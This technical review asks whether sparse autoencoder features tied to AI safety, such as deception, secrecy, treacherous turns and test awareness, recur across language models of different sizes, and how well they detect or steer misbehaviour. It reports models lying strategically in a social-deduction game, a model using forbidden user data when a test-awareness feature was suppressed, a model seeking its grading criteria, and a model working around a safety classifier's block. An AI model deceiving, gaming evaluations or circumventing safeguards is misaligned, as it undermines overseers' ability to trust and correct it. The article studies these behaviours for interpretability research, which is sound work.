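# Whether Safety-Relevant Sparse Autoencoder Features Recur in Language Models of Different Sizes

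## What a sparse autoencoder does, and two meanings of scale

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can interpret, called features. A single SAE may have millions of features. Some respond to things such as a famous bridge or an error in computer code, while others appear to represent concepts relevant to safety. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported features for deception, sycophancy and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Anyone who hopes to monitor or control models through such features needs to know whether they recur in the next model, which will probably be larger, and whether they mean the same thing there.

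### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers called an activation vector. The list has 2,048 entries in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B. Most of the SAEs relevant here take their input from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, which makes it a sensible place to look for what a model currently represents.

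Trying to interpret a network by finding what makes each neuron fire mostly fails, because one neuron may respond to several kinds of input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The residual stream is even harder to interpret this way, because nothing in a model's architecture ties a concept to any single coordinate there.

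The usual explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space and fits in more concepts than there are dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, when one concept is present, the others look faintly present too. This interference stays small as long as few concepts occur at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as having far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features.

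Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in a very small network. They trained it to compress five input features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them, and they varied how often the features were absent (their sparsity). When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and the evidence from full-size models is less direct. Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of their features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, so most of the features they sampled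 do not simply correspond to single neurons.

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. They wrote with one in mind, that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably devote a neuron. They concede that this definition is slightly circular. It also suggests that a larger model should contain the features of a smaller one, with less overlap between them.

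### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition by finding the directions. It works in two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list $z$ of feature activations, with one number for every feature in the dictionary, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, introduced for language models at OpenAI, the equations are

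$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each feature, and multiplying that row by the input gives the feature's score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets all the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one feature, so the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is a sum of k directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a learned offset $b$. Training adjusts the two matrices and the offset, over billions of tokens, to make the squared error as small as possible:

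$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2.$$

Nothing in this loss mentions concepts. Whatever meaning the features have comes from the pressure to rebuild every vector out of a few pieces.

Earlier SAEs had no TopK rule. They kept every positive score and used a loss with an added penalty, $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, that grows with the sum of the activations. The penalty also shrinks activations that should be large, and researchers have to tune $\lambda$ by trial to get the sparsity they want, whereas TopK sets the number of active features directly. Lieberum and colleagues use another variant, JumpReLU, in which each feature has its own learned threshold and the number of active features can vary between tokens. They also call the units "latents" and reserve "feature" for what the language model represents. Most other researchers call the units "features", which is harmless as long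 as the concept a reader attaches to a unit has a separate name.

In a toy example, activation vectors have three dimensions and the dictionary has four features, with k = 2 and an offset of zero. Each encoder row equals its feature's decoder direction, as it does at the start of Gao and colleagues' training runs. The token is the word "veuillez" in a French letter about an unpaid bill, and its activation vector is (1, 2, 3). The labels are invented.

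| Feature | Label | Decoder direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | French text | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | Courtesy | (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | Money owed | (0, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | Polite French formulas | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The score of feature 4 is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 2.2. TopK keeps features 3 and 4, and the decoder adds 3.0 × (0, 0, 1) to 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), which gives (1.32, 1.76, 3). Subtracting this from the original vector leaves (−0.32, 0.24, 0), so the squared error is 0.1024 + 0.0576 = 0.16, compared with the original's squared length of 14. Keeping all four features would raise the squared error to 4.84, because feature 4 overlaps with features 1 and 2 and the decoder would count the same content twice.

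If we remove feature 4 and change nothing else, TopK keeps features 2 and 3, the rebuilt vector is (0, 2, 3), and the error rises to 1. "Courtesy" is now active in the dictionary of three features but was inactive in the dictionary of four, even though the language model and the token are the same. A trained SAE would also adjust its encoder, but dictionary size still affects which features are active in real SAEs. As the dictionary grows, a broad feature is often replaced by several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting.

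Real reconstructions leave out much more than the toy does. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of an SAE of 16 million features, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. If a search doesn't find a feature for some concept, the model may still represent that concept in the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

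### How features get labels, and what steering is

Features come without names, so researchers label each one by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what those texts have in common. Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so a second language model usually gets the texts and writes a short description. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) tests each description by giving it to a model with a shuffled set of passages and having the model pick out the ones on which the feature fires. Researchers can also start from a concept and look for features that correspond to it. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes comparing examples that show a property with examples that do not, to find the features whose average activation differs most between the two sets.

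It is uncertain how far the labels can be trusted. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored high, but weaker ones were less specific. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. They had picked those four features because their meanings were simple. They had more trouble testing whether a feature fires every time its concept is present, which would matter more for a deception monitor. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a description covering every use of "stop" got a high score on an automated test. They expect this kind of error to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. Liu and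 Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a label drawn from texts is also only a correlation, because it doesn't show what would change in the model if the feature were absent.

Researchers address that gap with steering, which means changing a feature's strength while the model runs and watching the output. The common form replaces the activation vector $h$ with $h + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the feature's decoder direction and $\alpha$ is a chosen number, positive to strengthen the feature and negative to weaken it. In the toy case, adding twice the direction of feature 4 to (1, 2, 3) gives (2.2, 3.6, 3), and the later layers compute from that vector instead. To switch a feature off, researchers subtract its current activation times $d$ from $h$. Templeton and colleagues used a variant called clamping, which fixes the feature's activation at a set value.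 When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. In a more practical case from the Qwen Team, a model mixed Chinese into answers to English prompts until the researchers suppressed a feature for Chinese text.

Lieberum and colleagues note that the typical length of activation vectors varies by orders of magnitude between layers and sites within a model. The same value of $\alpha$ may therefore have a large effect in one layer and a negligible effect in another. Comparisons between models need a relative unit, such as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation.

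### Model size and dictionary size

"Scaling" in this literature can mean increasing the size of the language model (its parameters, its layers, and the length of its activation vectors) or the size of the dictionary, which is the number of features the SAE may learn. Researchers choose the dictionary size and can train both a small and a large dictionary on the same model. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Their title includes the word "scaling", and Claude 3 Sonnet is larger than the one-layer model in their earlier work, but within the paper only the dictionary size changes.

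A dictionary's nominal size can also overstate how many working features it has. About 65% of the features in the largest of these dictionaries were dead, meaning they never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest. By exact count, the largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many working ones.

The two scales are also linked. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a series of models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, and held k at 32. The larger the language model, the more features its SAE needed to reach the same reconstruction error, and the returns from adding features were poorer. So there is no neutral way to pair a small model with a large one. If both SAEs have the same number of features, the large model is described more coarsely. Keeping the number of features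 in a fixed ratio to the length of the activation vector changes both scales together. Matching the SAEs on reconstruction error also changes both, and the number of features required is known only after training several SAEs.

Training SAEs is expensive, so until recently few people outside the large laboratories could examine any of this. Open suites of trained SAEs have changed that. Gemma Scope covers Google's Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025), released in December 2025, covers the whole Gemma 3 family. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 SAEs trained on a single model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the Qwen Team released SAEs for seven Qwen models. The sizes below are for the residual stream.

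| Suite | Language models | Dictionary sizes | What can vary alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | 2B and 9B: seven sizes from 16K to 1M near the middle layer; 27B: 131K only | Dictionary size at 2B and 9B; model size at 131K |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 16K, 64K, 256K and 1M at four depths in every model | Either |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 32K and 128K | Dictionary size |
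| Qwen-Scope | Five dense models from 1.7B to 27B; mixture-of-experts models of 30B and 35B | Dense: 32K, 64K or 80K, always 16 times the vector length; mixture-of-experts: 32K and 128K | Neither, among the dense models |

Gemma Scope 2 is the best of the four for separating the effects of model size and dictionary size, since it has SAEs of four dictionary sizes for each of five model sizes, placed at matching relative depths. For one combination of dictionary size and sparsity, it also includes SAEs trained from different random starting points, which helps show how much two dictionaries differ by chance alone.

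In Qwen-Scope, larger dense models also have larger dictionaries, so a difference between the 1.7B and 8B models could come from either scale. Its mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters on each token, have two dictionary sizes each, but the number of active features doubles from 50 to 100 as the dictionary grows fourfold. A cleaner comparison is between Qwen3-1.7B and the 30B mixture-of-experts model, which both have activation vectors of 2,048 numbers and a 32K dictionary with 50 active features, though they differ in architecture as well as size. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained another set of autoencoders on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7B, 4B and 8B, with dictionaries of 16K and 65K for the smallest, and they promise to release the weights.

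Comparisons between suites are riskier than comparisons within one because suites prepare their data differently. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), both Gemma suites and Llama Scope leave out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, whereas Qwen-Scope discards extremely long activation vectors, using a threshold that its documentation does not specify. A feature could be missing from one suite and present in another only because of this difference. All of these models are also small compared with commercial ones. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so even its well-known features cannot be placed on the model-size axis.

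He, Wang and colleagues take the earlier suites as evidence that interpretable features emerge consistently across architectures. Recurrence is a stronger claim, because it requires a feature in one model to match a particular feature in another by some stated test. Suppose a small model with a small dictionary has a safety-relevant feature that people interpret as deception. The first question is whether a larger language model with the same dictionary size has a counterpart with the same meaning and the same effect under steering. The second is whether a larger dictionary for the original model has one.

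## What makes a feature safety-relevant

Templeton and colleagues call a feature safety-relevant if it is plausibly connected to a way AI systems may cause harm. They group the ones they found in Claude 3 Sonnet into security vulnerabilities and backdoors in code; bias; sycophancy, which is flattery or agreement meant to please; lying, deception and power-seeking; and dangerous or criminal content. A feature is included because a reader saw a link to harm in the texts that activate it. Weaknesses in the labels therefore affect which features are included, and another group of researchers could reasonably choose a different set.

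"Scaling Monosemanticity" cautions against reading too much into the existence of safety-relevant features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A useful deception monitor would have to detect actual lying.

### Four ways to search a dictionary

Templeton and colleagues searched for specific features in four ways. The simplest was to run a single prompt through the model and list the features most active on a chosen token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five included the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. But the most active features often reflect punctuation, syntax or particular words.

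The researchers filtered out much of this by using sets of prompts, keeping only features that were active on every positive prompt and, in many cases, inactive on a matching set of negative ones. Claude models wrote some of the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. For the unsafe-code feature, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to the feature activations on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs and looked for features whose activations differed between the two. They also started from a known feature and inspected others with nearly the same decoder direction.

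Attribution starts from the model's output instead of its input. Researchers pick two possible next tokens, A and B, and estimate how much each active feature contributes to the model's preference for A:

$$\text{attribution}_i = z_i\,\big(d_i \cdot \nabla_h(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big).$$

Here $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the scores the model gives the two tokens, and $z_i$ and $d_i$ are the feature's activation and decoder direction, as before. The gradient $\nabla_h$ measures how quickly the gap between the scores changes as the activation vector $h$ moves. Suppose the gradient in the toy example of the French letter is (0.5, 0.25, 0). Feature 4 has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an activation of 2.2, so its attribution is 2.2 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 1.1. Switching it off should reduce $\ell_A - \ell_B$ by about 1.1.

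The most active features can be quite different from the most influential ones. In one test, Claude 3 Sonnet was asked to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, had one of the five largest effects on the answer, "Sacramento", but was only the 70th most active. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten whose removal most affected the answer, compared with three of the ten most active. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example to some extent.

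They used the same method to see why the model refuses harmful requests. When a user asked how to synthesise methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" was a general harm feature, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. So a feature labelled "harm" can help the model behave safely, and a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the feature fired would also flag refusals.

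### The features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues name dozens of features, and the six below are among the most relevant to misaligned behaviour. Clamping strengths are multiples of each feature's usual maximum.

| Feature | Dictionary | Texts on which it is most active | Result of clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 1M | Code with security vulnerabilities | At 5×, the model writes C code with a buffer overflow and does not free the memory |
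| Sycophantic praise | 1M | Extravagant flattery, including of the emperor Nero | At 5×, it lavishes praise on a user who claims to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy or discreetness | 1M | Black operations, secret court orders | At 5×, it plans in its scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Influence and manipulation | 34M | Staying on a boss's radar, getting into people's heads | No transcript in the main text |
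| Biding time, hiding strength | 34M | Characters waiting for the right moment to take revenge | No transcript in the main text |
| Treacherous turns | 34M | Bait-and-switch tactics, broken promises | No transcript in the main text |

For the top three rows, the effect on behaviour matches the label. The evidence for the other three is weaker, because Templeton and colleagues write that the features in this group induce corresponding behaviour but work through only one example, secrecy. Each feature's number applies to only one dictionary, and they don't trace any of these six features into the other two dictionaries in the main text. We therefore can't tell from the main text whether the 1M dictionary already had a feature for treacherous turns, or whether that concept appeared only at 34M.

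The texts that activate these features are often more mundane than the features' labels. In AI safety, a treacherous turn is when an AI system that behaved well while weak turns on its overseers once it is strong enough. The feature labeled "treacherous turn" is most active on complaints about a company that introduces advertisements once it dominates its market, and on a prosecutor who breaks a promise. "Betrayal after gaining the upper hand" would describe these texts just as well and would sound less like evidence about the model's plans. Templeton and colleagues find it unsurprising that such features exist, because the training data must include many stories of betrayal, yes-men and killer robots.

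They say they have not shown that any of these features are useful for safety, only that many plausibly are. They also name two ways they might be misled. The dictionary could split concepts related to dishonesty in a messy way, much as larger dictionaries split a single San Francisco feature into several, and a feature's effect on the output could differ from what the texts that activate it suggest. In 2024 they had seen no evidence of either problem.

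### Three readings of a deception feature

A feature labelled "deception" could track at least three things. It might fire on text about deception, whether or not anybody is lying; when the model detects that somebody else is being deceptive; or when the model itself is deceiving someone. Monitoring a model for dishonesty requires a feature that tracks the model's own deception, although one that tracks deception by others might be enough for a company that filters fraudulent messages.

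Three passages help to separate the readings. The table gives the activity that each reading predicts.

| Passage | Topic | Recognition | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spy novel explains how agents learn to lie | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| A scam email offers a share of $41 million and never mentions fraud | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| A model with a secret role in a game tells the other players that it is on their side | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

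The spy novel passage should describe lying in general, because if one character is lying to another, the feature should be active under both the topic and recognition readings. In the game, the rules may discuss lying, and a topic feature would then fire while the model reads them, so researchers have to look at the tokens of the model's reply, where it makes the false claim.

A real feature can fit more than one reading. The scam-email feature in Claude 3 Sonnet's 34M dictionary fires on actual scam messages, as the recognition reading predicts, and on people discussing them, as the topic reading predicts. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to ten times its maximum activation, the model wrote an email asking for $1,000,000, which it normally refuses to do. Even then, it is not clear that the model was deceiving anyone, because it drafted the deceptive text after a user asked for an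 email requesting money.

Top-activating texts are poor evidence that a feature plays a role in the model's own conduct. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on data that included no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, so the texts behind the secrecy label were all by or about someone other than Claude. Steering provides some further evidence, since clamping the secrecy feature to five times its usual maximum made the model plan a lie, but it doesn't show that the feature is active when the model lies without steering.

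*Scaling Monosemanticity* examines one untruth that the model told without any steering. Asked to forget a word, which a transformer can't do on request, the model claimed to have done so. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. Clamping that feature to twice its maximum activation led the model to reveal the word and explain that it can't forget information. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The researchers remark that they might not have predicted the conflict feature's involvement.

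Two models of different sizes could each have a feature labelled "deception", with similar top-activating texts, while one feature tracks the topic of deception and the other tracks whether the model is being deceptive. Only the second would work as a lie detector, so matching labels would not show that the same safety-relevant feature recurs.

### The Secret Agenda

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features labelled "deception" respond when a model lies. They adapted the social deduction board game Secret Hitler into a text game with three Liberals, one Fascist and a Fascist Leader, who wins if the others elect him president. The model plays the Fascist Leader. It is given a prewritten transcript of the first five rounds and must then write its speech as a candidate in the sixth, just after two players have asked it directly which party it belongs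 to. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and the new president can pardon violations.

All 38 models tested lied at least once. The rates varied; Grok 3, for example, lied in two of ten trials. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, too few for most statistical comparisons. Models also lied in variants of the game without political terms, such as one with snails and slugs. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so the game doesn't show that models lie spontaneously. This is less of a problem for testing a detector, which requires a clear false statement that the model has a reason to make.

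The researchers then searched a 16K dictionary from Gemma Scope for labels such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "falsehood", and checked which of these features were active during the lies. The features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most examples. They were also inactive on selected transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which a simulated stockbroker concealed insider trading from its managers. Of the expected features, only "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably. The Claude 3 Sonnet feature that made the model plan a lie was also labelled "secrecy", but a shared word in two labels is weak evidence that the features correspond.

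The steering experiments used a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a dictionary and an online tool from Goodfire, an interpretability company. The tool's settings range from −1, which suppresses a feature completely, to +1, which maximises it. The researchers hand-picked more than 100 features on deception, lying, scheming, identity and related concepts. When the model was the leader of the slugs, it still claimed to be a snail even with "tactical deception and misdirection methods" at −1, and it also lied with that feature at +1. Steering a feature about bananas stopped the model from mentioning them, so the tool was working.

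DeLeeuw and colleagues report only three exceptions. Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented the lie but left the text barely coherent. Maximising a feature about linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Only one feature, when maximised, made the model lie in response to prompts that did not otherwise lead to lies, and its label, "People falling for deception or trickery", describes the victims of deception.

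### Labels, dictionary or idea

One possible explanation for this failure is that the labels are wrong, or correct only as descriptions of a topic. They describe the texts on which each feature fires, and texts about political falsehoods have little in common with the sentence "I am a Liberal". Consistent with this, the labelled features did not fire when the model lied, and steering them sometimes changed how it lied but not whether it lied.

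The dictionary could also lack the right feature. This test used a 16K dictionary, the smallest that Gemma Scope offers. According to Templeton and colleagues, a dictionary tends to include a dedicated feature for a concept only if the concept is common enough for the dictionary's size. To include a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need about a billion working features. They measured this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and nobody knows how often training data contains anything like a model's own strategic lie.

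A more troubling explanation is that the model may have no deception feature. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that strategic deception could emerge from computations spread over many features. A model told to win a game might also represent its false claim as an ordinary move, in which case we wouldn't expect a deception feature to fire.

Comparing SAE features with raw activations helps to separate these explanations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared classifiers that detect deception from Gemma 2 27B's activations, about two-thirds of the way through the model, with classifiers that use SAE features at the same depth. The features did about as well or slightly worse on most datasets, and improved some scores only when the setting also involved pressure to cause harm. The SAE therefore seems to preserve most of the information about deception, which counts against the second explanation,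 at least for that model. But a classifier can combine many features, so its success doesn't imply that any single feature means "the model is lying".

The natural objection to *The Secret Agenda* is that it should have chosen features by comparing activations when the model deceives and when it doesn't, instead of by label. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) gave a model truthful or deceptive instructions and picked the two features at each layer whose activations differed most. At layer 16, the selected features were active almost only under truthful instructions, and at layer 32 mainly under deceptive ones. The separation was nearly complete. However, the instructions themselves differed between the two groups of prompts, so these features might respond to being told to lie rather than to lying.

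In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues used contrast to select features. They wrote 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted a Llama 70B model's responses into those that carried out the trade, those that found the trade without executing it, and refusals. They then ranked features by the difference in average activation between trades and refusals. Trades and refusals formed visibly separate clusters in dictionaries for an 8B and a 70B Llama model, each with 65K features. The researchers see this as a sign that representations of ethical decisions may be robust across model sizes.

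The data don't fully support that conclusion. The most discriminating features in the 8B dictionary were labelled "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". One would expect these concepts when a model trades rather than declines to, whether or not it represents the trade as wrong. The features in the 70B dictionary had no labels, and the researchers didn't match individual features between the two dictionaries. A convincing contrastive pair would keep the game, the question and the wording fixed, and vary only whether the model's answer is true.

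Contrasting activations can also fail without a dictionary of features. Templeton and colleagues took the few positive and negative examples that had led them to a feature and subtracted one group's activations from the other's. They couldn't interpret the resulting directions, and steering along them mostly failed, even where steering the feature worked. They stress that this holds only for very small sets of examples. Contrast can also be used to choose among a dictionary's existing features, and Anthropic's safety testing has since moved toward this combined approach.

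### Deception and test awareness in system cards

In Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a document describing the new model's tests and risks, researchers used SAE features to study whether the model recognises tests and behaves better as a result. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training and responded to emails designed to lure the model into blackmail. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that Anthropic also steered the model with directions from pairs of sentences that called a scenario fictional or real.

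Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature made unethical behaviour more likely. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to train a content-moderation model under strong pressure to score well, and had access to user data marked "do not use". It normally excluded the data. With the feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that doing so violated the policy. None of these interventions made it behave worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1, two earlier models.

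The feature was much weaker as a predictor. Anthropic ran 100 test prompts ten times each on an earlier version of the model and checked whether four features related to test awareness distinguished misaligned responses from aligned ones when the model didn't mention being tested. They did so slightly better than chance. So a feature can have a clear effect when researchers change it, yet explain little of the variation in the model's ordinary behaviour. Anthropic also notes that strategic deception isn't needed to explain the results, because recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

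Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an automated pipeline that built contrasting pairs of examples to select SAE features for a list of concepts, including deception, reward hacking and awareness of tests. The researchers recorded each feature's maximum activation on training transcripts and flagged any transcript whose activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. They then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. This last step removes the most obvious false alarms from topic features that remained after selecting features by contrast.

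Some of the remaining cases seem to involve the model's own conduct. A "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched a file system for the criteria it would be graded on. In another case, a safety classifier blocked the model from adding a dangerous permission setting to a script, and the model left a gap where the user could add it later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired as the model wrote this plan, although the text mentioned none of them.

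Anthropic interprets the second case cautiously. A separate tool that describes activations in words indicated that the model saw its workaround as legitimate, so the features seem to have tracked the circumvention without showing that the model thought it was wrong. The overview in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* goes further, treating features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion in a set of cover-up episodes, including a blocked permission request, as a sign that early versions were aware that their actions were deceptive. The more detailed account supports a weaker claim, at least for the blocked request.

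Steering in Mythos Preview also produced a result that complicates comparisons between models. In one session, the model was searching a computer's memory for login credentials. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Weakening the same feature also reduced the searching, but the model carried on with the task by ordinary means. In other settings, moderate strengthening increased misbehaviour, but further strengthening led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the forbidden action and a negative attitude towards it. If Llama's deception features work similarly, DeLeeuw and colleagues could have missed an effect at intermediate strengths, since they report results mainly for the two ends of the scale.

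Strengthening Claude 3 Sonnet's unsafe-code feature had the opposite effect and made the model write vulnerable code. The two labels are almost the same, but the tasks, dictionaries and units of steering strength were different. Templeton and colleagues used multiples of the feature's maximum activation, whereas the Mythos Preview researchers used fractions of the typical length of an activation vector. The two results could come from one feature that the newer model uses differently, or from two features with similar names.

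## When two features count as the same

Researchers use at least four criteria for calling two features "the same", including a shared label. A pair can meet one of those below and fail the other three.

- Activation: both models read the same text, and the two features fire on the same tokens. The usual score is a correlation.
- Geometry: the two features sit in the same place relative to other features. If "apology" lies near "regret" and far from "French text" in one dictionary, its counterpart should do so in the other. SVCCA and RSA, two statistics for comparing whole feature spaces, are tests of this kind.
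- Meaning: the two features have the same description.
- Effect: strengthening or removing each feature changes the two models' behaviour in the same way.

When both dictionaries come from the same layer of the same model, researchers can compare features with less computation by taking the cosine between their decoder directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Most of the evidence on recurrence within one model is based on this measure.

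### A correlation on six tokens

Suppose a small and a large model both process the sentence "I am so sorry about that", and each has a feature labelled "apology". The activations in this example are invented.

| Token | I | am | so | sorry | about | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Large model's feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Both features have a mean activation of 1. Subtracting it gives (−1, −1, −1, 3, 1, −1) for the small model and (−1, −1, −1, 5, −1, −1) for the large one. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 15 − 1 + 1 = 18. The squares of the first list add up to 14 and those of the second to 30, so the correlation is

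$$r = \frac{18}{\sqrt{14 \times 30}} \approx 0.88.$$

If the large model's activations were all ten times bigger, r would not change, which is useful when comparing models whose activation vectors have very different typical norms. The calculation also doesn't use decoder directions, so the two models' vectors can have different numbers of dimensions.

Comparing activations token by token requires both models to split the text into the same tokens. If they don't, researchers have to line up the activations by word or by sentence. The choice of text also affects the correlations. In emails from a delivery company, "sorry" and "delay" may appear together so often that an apology feature correlates with a feature for late parcels, and researchers would need other text to tell the two features apart.

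### Pairs that pass one test and fail another

Two features can activate on much the same text but affect their models' outputs differently. For example, an apology feature in a small model and one in a large model might have the same description and a correlation of 0.9 over a million tokens. If someone strengthens each feature and asks both models for the time of the next train, the small model might answer "I'm so sorry, I do apologise", while the large model gives the time in a slightly more formal tone.

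Two features can fire on the same text and have different effects because the encoder determines when a feature fires, while its effect depends on the decoder direction and on how later layers process it. Either feature would work for flagging apologies in a transcript, but only the small model's would work for controlling them.

Two features can also have the same effect but fire on different text. One model might have a feature that fires on apologies and another a feature that fires on complaints. Strengthening either could make the model apologise, since apologies tend to follow complaints. These features would pass the effect test even though their activations are almost uncorrelated. A safety monitor moved from one model to the other would raise its alarm at the wrong times.

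Two features can share a description without ever firing on the same token. "Expressions of apology" could describe both a feature that fires on the word "sorry" and one that fires on "we regret to inform you". Comparing features by their geometry can also mislead, because two different features may have similar distances to the other features. "Apology" and "thanks" might both lie close to "courtesy" and "letters" and far from everything else, so a comparison of distances alone could easily swap them.

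The best measurements of how often the effect test fails come from vision models. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs from different random starting points on the same layer of an image encoder, paired their features by decoder direction, and removed each feature of a pair in turn. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes in the encoder's output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Across three combinations of encoder, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed.

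Close directions were necessary but not sufficient. No pair passed in these three settings unless its encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7, yet in the worst setting 208 of the 512 pairs that met this condition still failed. Li gives a formula for how much two features differ in what they add to the layer:

$$\text{error} = 1 + s^2 - 2\,s\,c\,\rho,$$

where c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' lists of activations, and s is the ratio of those lists' overall sizes. With s = 1 and c = 0.95, a pair whose activations agree well (ρ = 0.95) has an error of about 0.2, under the limit of 0.25. If the activations agree less well (ρ = 0.7), the error is 0.67 and the pair fails, although its directions are just as close as before.

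A rule based on this formula mispredicted the outcome for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images, so researchers can mostly skip the effect test when comparing features within one model. They can't skip it when comparing features between models of different widths, because the formula requires both decoder directions to be in the same space.

### Why raw directions cannot be compared between models

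Cosine similarity is undefined between a decoder direction from Qwen3-1.7B and one from Qwen3-8B, because it multiplies matching entries and the Qwen3-8B direction has twice as many.

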